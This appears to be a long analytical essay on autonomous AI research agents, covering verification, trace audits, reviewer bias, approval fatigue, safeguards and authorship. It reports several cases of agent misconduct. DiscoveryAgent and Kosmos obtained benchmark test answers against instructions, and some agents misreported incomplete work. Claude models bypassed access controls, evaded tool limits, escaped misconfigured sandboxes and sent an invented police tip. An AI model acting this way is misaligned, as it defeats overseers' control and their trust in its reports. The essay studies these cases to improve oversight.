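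Errors in interpretation do the most damage, because interpretations are usually what a scientist takes from a report and what a system builds on in its next cycle. The sample contains about six interpretations per report. If each has a 57.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all six are right is about 4%. A scientist can use such a report as a list of leads, but would have to check any interpretation before acting on it.

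### The protein labels

Queen and colleagues had planned to include Kosmos in their protein comparison too, but excluded it after discovering that it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet during its run. A model built with access to the answers can score well without being able to predict anything.

Kosmos may not have been trying to cheat, since a system that searches widely for relevant material will sooner or later find the answers to a public benchmark. In its own unattended run on the task, DiscoveryAgent also downloaded test data, despite instructions not to. A held-out dataset is a good verifier only if the agents can't reach it. Developers who let agents search the web therefore need to block the sources of the answers and examine what the agents downloaded, because the final score doesn't show whether the agents obtained the answers.

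### What agents do with evidence

Queen and colleagues cite two studies of how AI systems reach their results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist for four bad practices: picking easy benchmarks, using test data during development, misusing metrics and reporting only successes. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the language models could not have seen the answers in training.

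The test for data leakage used deliberately wrong labels. If a random 20% of the test labels are flipped, a program that applies the rule perfectly will match only about 80% of them, so a higher score suggests that the system has seen the test set. Neither system had, but both sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the supplied one, and didn't mention it in their papers.

Luo and colleagues did find bias in how the systems chose which experiments to report. Both systems could see the test results when choosing, and they favoured experiments that did well on the test even when the training or validation results were weak. This inflates scores even if every reported number is accurate. Suppose ten methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the system tries each on 1,000 test items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points. The best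 of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the winner would appear to reach about 72.2%. ScientistTwo also picks its winning idea by results on the full benchmark, so some of its smaller gains could be due to this kind of luck. Queen and colleagues avoided the problem in the star task by choosing each system's classifier without looking at the test scores.

The second study is much larger. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as simulating molecules. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as working out which ions are in a solution. A language model then labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and marked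 which steps drew on which. These patterns emerged:

| Pattern in the trace | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent gathers evidence and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and never tests it | 53% |
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent revises a belief after evidence refutes it | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% rate is less serious than it sounds. It was highest, at 82%, on tasks with a known procedure, which agents do best, and lowest, at 60%, on tasks that require hypotheses. An agent that checks a file and finds nothing unusual may have no reason to mention it again. The 26% rate is harder to discount, although some agents may never have encountered evidence that refuted them. The work also used older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS), so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

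Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that improving the software around a model can't fix the problem. They found that the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of software for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple agent loops, which is a weak test of whether an orchestrator, a reviewer agent or a shared memory would help. Their result on repeated attempts is more worrying for unattended use. On the two hardest kinds of chemical task, the probability that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts. An agent that succeeds about half the time would show this pattern, since 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

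More recent tests suggest that the habit persists. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) compared agents' answers to the same questions after a harmless edit to the data, after removal of the evidence for the expected answer, and after reversal of that evidence. The answers stayed the same after harmless edits, but the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit after the evidence was removed. They often noticed that it was missing and gave the expected answer anyway. Most of the runs that kept their answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict, so they probably weren't showing a scientist's reasonable distrust of data that contradict established biology.

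An agent that answers from memory will often be right about established science, so ordinary benchmarks don't reveal that it is relying on memory. It will do worst on findings that contradict the textbooks, where a research system would be most valuable.

*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes an agent asked to find a timing measurement that distinguishes between types of particle in a detector. The agent looked at the data and correctly rejected a false claim about electrons in its prompt. It then chose the spread of the arrival times as its main measurement and defended the choice with three claims that its own tables refuted. This is the same weakness as in the Kosmos reports, where the numbers were also right but the explanation was wrong. Only three of 15 agents found a timing measurement that worked across all the conditions tested, and all three had received a prompt that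 named suitable candidates. None of the five agents with a fully open prompt succeeded.

### Tests of open-ended research

Most tests of AI research give the system a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for computing to answer each question. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

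The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Both authors were impressed by this and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The problems were mostly errors of judgement. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, dropped it after a small test on hand-picked or synthetic data, and settled for something weaker. The agent on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The other tried six statistics of its own design, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Neither spent half of its $3,000. Both had AI reviewers to consult, who raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing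 the research.

One of those reviewers was the Stanford tool that supplied ScientistTwo's held-out grades. Kirgis and colleagues found it the most lenient of the tools they used, and it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected. ScientistTwo's 72.1% acceptance rate from the same tool, across all its papers, is therefore less impressive than it looks.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the failures recurred when the team repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents tended to give up attractive claims when the data didn't support them, which makes their reports more trustworthy even though the research was poor.

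*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports a similar result from a benchmark of open scientific problems. The agents had detailed instructions, no time limit and up to five attempts, but every submission was incomplete or fell short of the scientist's standard. One cause was that agents checked their own work too leniently. In one run, the agent's checking program reported that all 41 experiments were complete, but four others in the original plan had never been scheduled. The agent kept relying on the program in later reviews without comparing it with the plan. Agents also ran fewer experiments than required or substituted an easier comparison without asking. When an unattended system reports that a run is complete, it may therefore have finished only the work it chose to do.

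Agents have done much better when the goal is a number that software can check. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents outperformed human experts at optimising small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. They caution that improving a score leaves out much of research, such as choosing which hypotheses to consider and deciding what evidence would settle the question.

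### Why a verifier makes such a difference

ScientistTwo and the agents that wrote the rejected papers both used Claude Opus 4.8, but their software, graders and tasks differed. ScientistTwo had a published score to beat and could discard every idea that failed to beat it. The agents working on open questions had no comparable way to tell whether an idea was good.

Suppose a share *p* of a system's ideas are right, and a test passes right ideas with probability *s* and wrong ones with probability *f*. The probability that an idea is right once it has passed is

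*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With a perfect verifier, *f* = 0 and the probability that a passing result is correct is 1, however small *p* is. Even if only one in 10,000 of the model's ideas is right, the system can keep trying until one passes, and the verifier makes that result as reliable as a careful expert's work.

Computing and mathematics come closest to this ideal. In AlphaEvolve, which Kirgis and colleagues include in their survey of earlier work, a language model proposes programs and software scores each one. Its developers report improvements on mathematical and computing tasks.

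A claim about every possible input, such as that an algorithm always gives the right answer, needs a proof rather than a score on test cases. Other mathematicians can check a proof line by line without knowing how the model found it, and a computer can check it quickly if it is written in a formal language. The number of failed attempts before the right one doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

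The biomedical AI researcher Marinka Zitnik argued in August 2026 that each test in biology is slow, costly and only partly informative. Suppose there are 100 proposed mechanisms for how velorin, the fictional liver drug, reduces inflammation, and only one is right. Suppose also that an animal experiment supports a right mechanism 80% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. The table shows how much confidence in a mechanism would be justified after repeated experiments support it.

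| Independent experiments in support | Probability that the mechanism is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 98% |

A laboratory that runs ten two-month experiments at a time would need 20 months to test all 100 mechanisms once, so a system can't search through them overnight as it might with a proof checker. About five wrong mechanisms would pass, and the right one might pass too. The later rows also depend on the experiments being independent. If all three experiments took the treated samples in the morning and the untreated ones in the evening, the second and third would repeat the first one's mistake and add almost no evidence.

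Success in fields where results are easy to check is some evidence that a model can help in biology, because it requires at least some good ideas, and a model with better ideas would help biologists too. If 30% of the proposed mechanisms were right instead of 1%, a single supporting experiment would raise the probability to 87%. But a success in mathematics shows only that *p* is large enough for one of possibly very many attempts to succeed. Biology needs a high *p* because each attempt is expensive, and a correct proof doesn't show how high *p* was.

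Many scientific questions have a verifier for only part of the answer. Testing DiscoveryAgent's classifier on held-out stars can show that it is accurate, but not why one type of star varies as it does. In the Kosmos study of cooled mice, another analyst could confirm within days that nucleotide metabolism changed most, because the data and code already exist. But running more cycles on the same snapshots could never show whether the cells were recycling nucleotides or making new ones.

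## Can a person check the work of a long run?

When no verifier can settle a question, a person has to judge whether the work supports the conclusion. A human checkpoint lets a scientist do this, but it helps only if the scientist can see what is wrong. An average Kosmos run executes 42,000 lines of code. Reading them once at 500 lines an hour, which is fast for someone looking for mistakes, would take 84 hours, at least seven times as long as the run.

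Reading only the final report saves time, but the report leaves out most of what could reveal a mistake, such as how DiscoveryAgent's code had misidentified paralogs in the immune-cell study. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers tell users to check an agent's work but don't give them the means to do it. Even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice because the relevant details are scattered across components that change or disappear.

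### Giving the reading to an audit agent

Queen and colleagues use an audit agent that searches the trace to answer a scientist's questions, such as where a number came from, which code implements a method or why the system made a decision. The read-only version can't edit files or fetch anything from the web, so it has to rely on existing records. A second version can also run new analyses, which it keeps in a separate folder so that nobody mistakes them for the original work. In the home-insurance study, for example, it extended a comparison of 2018 and 2023 back to 2013 and found that Florida's median premium had risen by 83% over the decade.

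To measure how well audits catch errors, the team used the final reports of three systems on the star-classification task: DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a coding agent working in a loop. They extracted 50 claims from each report and falsified 25 of them, repeating this with five different selections. They falsified claims by altering a number or sample size, removing a caveat, exaggerating an effect or describing a validation test that never took place. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

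With DiscoveryAgent's trace, the auditor had an *F*₁ score of 0.965, but with only the report it scored 0.268. *F*₁ here combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that the auditor flagged. An auditor that caught 24 of the 25 false claims and wrongly flagged one true claim would score 0.96. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the auditor with only the report probably flagged very few. If at least half of its flags were right, it found about four or five of the false claims. A report can be consistent and still false, so an auditor without the trace has little evidence to check it against.

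The auditor did worse with the other two systems' traces, although they usually contained the evidence. Kosmos had stored its work in 50 separate bundles of notebooks, transcripts and outputs. One falsified claim gave the coverage of a colour band in the star data as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. The auditor caught it in only three of six audits, because the dataset summary pointed to another file for the true value. The coding agent had left one large folder of logs, code and figures. In three audits, the auditor never noticed that the agent's report no longer included a warning about using the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence for that warning was spread across several unlinked experiments. Two cheaper auditing models lost more accuracy on these traces than on DiscoveryAgent's, so good organisation seems to matter more when the auditor is weaker.

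Queen and colleagues designed both the test and DiscoveryAgent, the system that did best on it. The false claims about the other systems might also have been harder to spot, so the researchers had language models rate how hard each one was to spot without being shown which system it concerned. DiscoveryAgent still did best among claims of similar difficulty.

The score would look less impressive on an ordinary report, where far fewer than half the claims are false. Suppose an auditor catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of true ones. In a report with 100 claims, five of them false, the auditor would flag about five false claims and four true ones, so a person would still have to check every flagged claim.

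A more basic limit is that every planted error was a mismatch between the report and the trace. The two can agree even when the research itself is wrong. In the invented mouse study with the mismatched sampling times, an auditor would find that the trace fully supports the claim about fat-burning genes. Queen and colleagues accept that their experiment doesn't measure scientific correctness. Audits can uncover mistakes in the research, as they did with the paralogs, but someone has to question the method as well as check that the report describes it accurately.

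Luo and colleagues separately tested whether an AI auditor could detect flaws in the research process, such as choosing which experiments to report by their test results. The auditor's accuracy was 51%, little better than chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. They therefore want journals and conferences to require logs and code for any research that an AI system carried out alone. Even with these, their auditor made many more mistakes than Queen and colleagues' did, perhaps because bad decisions are harder to recognise than altered claims, although the two studies also used different models.

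### What reviewers found in an hour

The second experiment tested human reviewers. Queen and colleagues generated a paper about an early stage of the unattended protein run, then inserted 36 errors. They chose these from 75 that language models had proposed, after removing duplicates, easy errors and errors that would be almost impossible to find in the time available. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review the paper. Four, chosen at random, had the paper and the code, and could search by keyword but not use AI tools. The other four also had the trace and a read-only audit agent.

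| | Paper and code only | With audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

In an hour, the four people without the audit agent found one inserted error between them. Those with it did 14 times better, but each still missed about nine-tenths of the 36 inserted errors.

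With groups this small, one unusually careful reviewer could change the averages a lot. The groups also differed in two ways, since one had both an AI assistant and a trace for it to search. Many scientists would now give the paper and code to an ordinary coding assistant, and the study doesn't show how much an audit agent adds to that. A third group with an ordinary assistant but no trace would have shown this.

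The audit group also reported 19 problems that matched no inserted error. Some may have been real faults in the original paper, and others false alarms. The agent did raise some false alarms. In one session, it reported a statistical inconsistency, then withdrew the claim when the reviewer pointed to a figure that explained it. A less confident reviewer might have recorded the inconsistency as an error. Even finding all 36 errors would only have restored an accurate description of the run, whose conclusions could still be wrong.

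### The download of test data

An audit also showed Queen and colleagues a serious problem that nobody had planted: the forbidden download of test data during DiscoveryAgent's unattended protein run. The audit agent traced stored predictions of mutation effects, which the run was using, to the download and identified the round in which it happened.

Any choice the system made after the download could have benefited from the answers. The earlier work was unaffected, so the team restored a saved state from the end of round 5 and restarted the run at round 6 with tighter restrictions. The software now blocked the known web sources of the benchmark's results, screened the coding agent's file operations and commands for attempts to reach outside its working folder, and ended any session that wrote a file outside that folder. Afterwards, audit agents searched the later rounds and the separate run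 that a scientist had steered, and found no further access to test data.

Without the trace, the team might have reported an inflated score. They also needed the saved state to discard the bad work without losing five good rounds. Kosmos had also retrieved answers to this benchmark, but it dropped out of the comparison instead of getting a second attempt as DiscoveryAgent did. Kosmos runs as an online service that gave the team little control.

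The episode also shows the limits of checking afterwards. An instruction failed to prevent the download, and the audit found it only after the system had used the data. Blocking known sources doesn't stop an agent from finding a copy elsewhere, and an audit can find a download only if the trace recorded it.

### Matching numbers to measurements

Some checks need neither a person nor a language model. In AutoResearchClaw, for example, software compares a paper's numbers with a registry of measurements. Liu and colleagues explain that the registry holds the mean, the spread and the individual results for each experimental condition. The software fills in the results tables directly from these records before the writing agent starts. Once the draft exists, the software extracts each number and looks for a match under the same condition, so one method's score can't support a claim about another.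 If a number in the main sections has no match, the software rejects the paper. Elsewhere, it only replaces the number with a visible placeholder.

References go through a similar process. The software searches for each one by identifier or title in up to four databases. A language model then checks its relevance and classifies it as verified, suspicious or invented, and the system deletes those classified as invented.

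Liu and colleagues tested the value of this verification by removing it and running ten topics without human involvement, again keeping the best of three attempts. The number of accepted papers rose from three to five, but the team found that three of the five contained values that did not appear in any measurement record. That left two sound papers instead of three, though there were too few papers for that difference to mean much. It is more worrying that three papers with invented results were accepted, because anyone who judged the system by its acceptance rate would have concluded that the check did harm.

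Checking that reported numbers match the code's output catches only one kind of falsehood. Topic T10 passed with eight identical zeros because the code had produced them. The check would probably catch some of the changes in Queen and colleagues' first experiment, such as an altered value or sample size, but it would miss a deleted caveat or a validation test that never took place.

### Why AI reviewers can't simply replace people

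An AI reviewer can read for meaning and never runs out of time, but AI reviewers have given overly generous scores since the first systems of this kind. In January 2025, Schmidgall and colleagues reported that Agent Laboratory's papers averaged 6.1 out of 10 from the automated reviewer and 3.8 from people. The automated scores were higher even for clarity, averaging 3.6 out of 4 compared with 2.4 from people.

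Much newer models show the same tendency. *NORA* (2026) describes a research system for geographic data. Six experts and three AI reviewers, running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the same three reports on seven qualities. These are the averages on a ten-point scale:

| Quality | Experts | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Writing | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Rigour | 5.2 | 8.2 |
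| All seven qualities | 6.01 | 7.73 |

The experts and the AI reviewers agreed about the code but differed by three points on rigour, where a mistake does the most damage. One report used old street-view images to estimate how high the ground floors of houses stand in a flood-prone town in New Jersey. The system took its list of buildings from a public map without detecting that the map was incomplete, and the missing buildings affected every later statistic. The experts gave this report 4.7 for rigour, and the AI reviewers gave it 8.0. The scores don't show who noticed the problem with the map, but spotting it takes experience with such maps more than close reading of the report.

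Experts are not a perfect standard either. For the third report, individual experts' average scores ranged from 3.9 to 8.1, while those of the three AI reviewers ranged from 7.7 to 8.6. The experts' disagreement is useful because it shows readers that the report's quality is in doubt, which they could not tell from the AI reviewers' uniformly high scores.

Agent Laboratory's automated scores did not predict the human ones, so subtracting two points from each to correct for the AI reviewers' generosity wouldn't have worked. Such a correction works even less well once a system revises its papers to please the reviewer. Sun and colleagues describe a draft from AGON that scored highly with AI reviewers built on several companies' models, although human readers found its abstract absurd. The abstract began, "In eight of the nine experiments that we conducted". They attribute this to repeated revision,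 which they say pushed the draft towards whatever the reviewers rewarded and away from anything a scientist would write. AGON now has separate agents that check for signs of this drift after each revision.

Sun and colleagues also list 22 ways their system fails, and class ten of them as undetectable without human scientific judgement. Examples are overlooking an anomalous result and blaming a plausible but false cause. These are the developers' own classifications rather than measurements, and better models could shorten the list. For now, AI reviewers are more useful for the specific problems they point out than for their overall scores, because a person can check whether a specific problem is real.

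### Approving out of habit

People who check automated work can show automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The report cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

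Repeated approval requests add to the problem. Claude Code has traditionally asked for permission before running many of its commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

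Anthropic published these results to support a feature that replaces most of the requests with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. These caveats don't easily explain the decline during sessions, although people who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier research on phone permissions and security warnings, which found that showing people a request doesn't ensure that they understand it.

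Figures like these can change whether a checkpoint is worthwhile. In the earlier example of a 20% chance of wasting ten hours, a reviewer who caught the mistake half the time saved an hour on average. A reviewer who caught it 13.6% of the time would save about 16 minutes, barely enough to justify a 15-minute review, and one who caught it 5% of the time would save six minutes. Reviewing an analysis differs from approving a command, but a scientist who has approved dozens of routine steps may be no more attentive than the testers were.

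People seem to pay more attention when they have a real choice to make. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. A research system could therefore ask a person to decide on the next hypothesis and leave individual commands to software. Queen and colleagues report that this arrangement reduced approval fatigue for the astronomer who worked with DiscoveryAgent. People can also approve fewer actions without paying less attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

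However, a person who approves a plan hasn't checked the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A scientist would make a similar mistake by approving a sensible hypothesis and assuming that the analysis tested it. The uncorrected ScientistTwo papers whose methods didn't match their code show why that assumption is risky.

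Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people may lose the skills they need for oversight. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. A biologist who no longer analyses data may become worse at recognising a bad analysis. There is still little evidence of this with research agents, and Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on studies of other kinds of AI use.

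Audit agents could make automation bias worse if scientists treat the label "supported" as proof. Mitchell and colleagues describe another bias, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. To guard against this, a scientist could write down what a sound analysis would need to include, and what result would be surprising, before opening the report or questioning the audit agent.

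### Deciding which papers to read

A system can also produce more papers than anyone has time to audit. FARS, an autonomous research system, ran for more than 417 hours starting in February 2026 and produced over 166 papers. Auditing each for even an hour would take one person more than four working weeks.

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes software that helps people decide what to check, and applies it to the first 103 of these papers. One view plots each paper's novelty against its review score and divides the papers into four groups at the medians. A scientist might start with the papers that score high on both, then look among the novel but low-scoring ones for good ideas with poor experiments. Another view shows which weaknesses reviewers tend to mention together. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missed related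 work and lacked statistical tests. Someone who sees the same fault in 30 papers can correct the system that produced them instead of commenting on each one.

The map is limited by its inputs. The review scores come from an AI reviewer, and about three-quarters of them lie between 5.0 and 6.0, so they barely separate most of the papers. Novelty is the average of 1/*f* over a paper's keywords, where *f* is how often a keyword occurs in the collection. A paper whose two keywords occur once and twice scores (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75, while one whose keywords occur 20 and 50 times scores 0.035. An old method under an invented name would therefore look highly novel. The novelty score also compares papers only with FARS's own papers, not with the published literature.

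Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the reviews of them may compound, and that domain experts have yet to evaluate the software. A paper with convincing invented results could easily score high. Scientists who use such a map should therefore also audit some papers at random, including ones with high scores, to find out how often the map misdirects them.

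## Which decisions should stay with a person?

Some decisions should stay with a person because a mistake could do harm that no later check can undo. If an audit shows that a run used the wrong comparison group, the scientist can restore a saved state and repeat the analysis, but cannot take back an email to a patient or separate two chemicals that a robot has mixed. People should also keep some decisions because somebody has to answer for the research if it turns out to be wrong, and because scientists may lose their grasp of their own field if software does most of their thinking.

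More reliable systems would do less accidental harm, but someone would still have to answer for the work, and a scientist who only read the reports might understand even less of it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) assumes that AI is better at research than people, and still gives people a role based on understanding and directing the research.

### Acts with outside effects

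Kosmos, DiscoveryAgent and BioAgents Deep Research mostly read and calculate. A mistake in this work wastes time and may mislead a reader, but it does no further damage until someone relies on it. Other steps a system might take have immediate effects, such as sending confidential data to another company, filling in a form on a website, recruiting volunteers, ordering materials or starting a machine in a laboratory.

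Some steps that look like reading or calculating also have outside effects. Search terms can disclose an unpublished idea to whoever runs the literature database. If an agent analyses patients' records with a language model on another company's computers, the records may leave the hospital. A useful test is whether a step changes anything or reveals information outside the project's own workspace.

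Whether anyone can reverse the step also matters. A laboratory can't undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, for example, whereas it can return gloves ordered by mistake. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, drew on interviews with 18 specialists, and its initial scheme for analysing the interviews listed reversibility separately from risk, autonomy and consequences for patients.

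Whether a review should come before or after the system acts depends on how reversible the action is. A review beforehand saves *p* × *L* × *c* on average, where *p* is the chance of a mistake, *L* is the avoidable loss and *c* is the chance that the review catches the mistake. If people can recover only a share *r* of the loss once the system has acted, a later review saves *p* × *L* × *c* × *r*. When *r* is close to zero, even a very careful later review saves almost nothing.

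### A study with 288 volunteers

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that carried out three psychological studies on visual memory and mental imagery. Its agents proposed hypotheses, designed the studies, calculated how many participants they needed, analysed the data and wrote the papers. A study took 17 hours of processing on average and cost about $114, plus about $4,500 in participant payments.

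People controlled the steps that affected participants, although the team calls the system autonomous. The researchers specified which tasks and questionnaires the agents could use, and supplied a web page with participant information and a consent form. The Bellberry Human Research Ethics Committee, in Australia, gave ethical approval. The agents then prepared a draft study on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. The system could have published the draft with a single command, but the researchers checked the settings and launched it by hand. Two experimenters monitored participants' messages throughout data collection, and the system never had access to identifying information.

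Under this arrangement, the agents could choose any hypothesis that the approved tasks could test, without seeking permission for each one. The check before launch also took little effort compared with what it protected. If the draft had a 5% chance of containing a mistake that would make the data useless, and the researchers had an 80% chance of catching it, the check would save an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $4,500 = $180, not counting the volunteers' wasted time or any harm to them. A check after the payments went out would save very little.

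Protecting the volunteers did not guarantee good science. The second and third studies reused data from the first. The agents calculated that the third study needed 566 participants, but only 277 people had provided meaningful data. It found negligible relationships between visual memory and spatial reasoning, but with so small a sample it could easily have missed a weak relationship. Wehr and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that owns the system, describe the work as comparable in rigour to that of experienced researchers.

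### What happens when an agent meets a restriction?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that an agent will stop when it reaches something it isn't allowed to do. In tests and internal use, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also bypassed access controls on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude also sent the police an invented tip.

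A collection of cases can't show how often agents do this. But research agents regularly meet similar obstacles, such as paywalled datasets or databases that limit downloads, and DiscoveryAgent has already downloaded test data against its instructions. Written instructions are therefore a weak safeguard for anything serious.

Software that blocks an action is stronger, but if it only returns an error message, the agent may try another route. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of finding a gap in the restrictions, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the software instead ends the task at the first blocked attempt and alerts a person, the chance stays at 2%. Harmless mistakes, such as a mistyped folder name, would then also interrupt the research, so designers might reserve this response for attempts to reach the internet, confidential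 files or equipment.

### Safeguards before autonomy

In *Risks of AI scientists*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that developers must put risk control ahead of greater autonomy. They warn against judging a system only by its output, because whether an action is safe can depend on the setting. Steps that are harmless on their own can also be harmful together. An agent might follow every step of a chemical procedure correctly and still produce a toxic by-product that an experienced chemist would have foreseen.

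They recommend that experts closely supervise agents wherever automatic safeguards are still immature, and that agents work independently only in well-understood, lower-risk situations. An agent should choose from a fixed list of actions, and in some cases should be able to read files but not change them. It should test risky procedures in a simulation first. For tools that could cause serious harm, a committee of experts might have to approve each use.

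Some of these safeguards work with nobody present because they don't depend on the agent's judgement. An agent with no means of payment can't order materials, even if it plans to. Similarly, an agent in a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment, can write and run code freely but can't reach files outside it or the internet. Much data analysis can be done in a sandbox because it needs only a copy of the data and a folder for the results.

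Sandboxes fail if people set them up badly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet through another organisation's misconfigured testing environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, so the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they show that a sandbox needs testing before anyone relies on it.

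Even a sandbox without gaps can't ensure that an analysis is sound, and permissions can't prevent every misuse of a permitted tool. An agent that may operate a heater can set it to the wrong temperature unless the software or the heater limits the range. Simulations help only with dangers that their designers knew to include.

Tang and colleagues would start a system on restricted, low-risk tasks and give it more freedom as it meets safety targets. This is reasonable for routine work, but a good record is limited evidence of safety. If a system has completed *n* independent runs without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 100 safe runs, that is 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 safe runs, and a new type of experiment would need a new record.

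Even one accident may be unacceptable in research that could endanger the public, such as some work in biology or chemistry. Experts should decide whether such work happens at all before a system begins it, even if the system has a good record on ordinary experiments. Tang and colleagues want specialised committees to assess the risk, because they don't think institutions should rely on researchers to disclose it.

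These proposals rest mainly on an analysis of what could go wrong, with little evidence on how often accidents happen or how many each safeguard would prevent. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that thorough checks slow a system down. It makes sense for the committee to review only the few tools that could cause serious harm, so that it doesn't start approving them out of habit.

### Who answers for the work?

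Responsibility for false results is a separate question from safety. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) argues that an AI system can't be an author because it isn't a moral agent. The paper compares AI systems to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage, but we hold the parent responsible, because the child can't yet act on moral principles and the parent had a duty to supervise. The paper argues that current AI systems can likewise cause a false claim to appear in a publication, but lack the moral understanding and motivation to be responsible for it. It acknowledges that philosophers dispute this and that future systems might be different.

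Responsibility therefore falls on the scientists who use the system. They must oversee it as they would a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, expecting mistakes and giving critical feedback. They must disclose its role, with details such as its name, its version and whether it designed or carried out experiments. They must also answer for the research after publication by responding to questions, sharing data, correcting errors and dealing with any allegations of misconduct.

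This could leave some papers with no author. If an agent does nearly everything and a scientist only makes minor suggestions, neither qualifies. Resnik and colleagues reply that people should contribute more from the beginning. Otherwise, they suggest, a person could audit the data, repeat an experiment or offer another interpretation, though they consider this less than ideal. An audit or a repeated experiment could improve the research, but a trivial contribution made to earn authorship would make the author list more misleading.

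The philosopher Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems can't answer for a paper, but says that scientific authorship doesn't require this of people either. For example, a statistician and a geneticist may write a paper together although neither could defend the other's part. He suggests three options: dropping responsibility as a requirement, keeping it and substantially changing current practice, or asking each author to take responsibility only for their own contribution.

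His argument is more about credit than oversight. Even if journals named an AI system as an author, readers who found a mistake would still need a person to investigate and correct it, so the case for keeping someone responsible doesn't depend on how the authorship dispute is resolved.

It is less clear what that person must do during a run. Someone could take responsibility for an unattended analysis by examining its trace before publication, so responsibility alone doesn't require approving every step. Resnik and colleagues prefer human involvement at several crucial points, even at some loss of efficiency, because they worry that scientists will delegate too much. They also think some types of work, such as carbon dating and molecular screening, might become highly automated.

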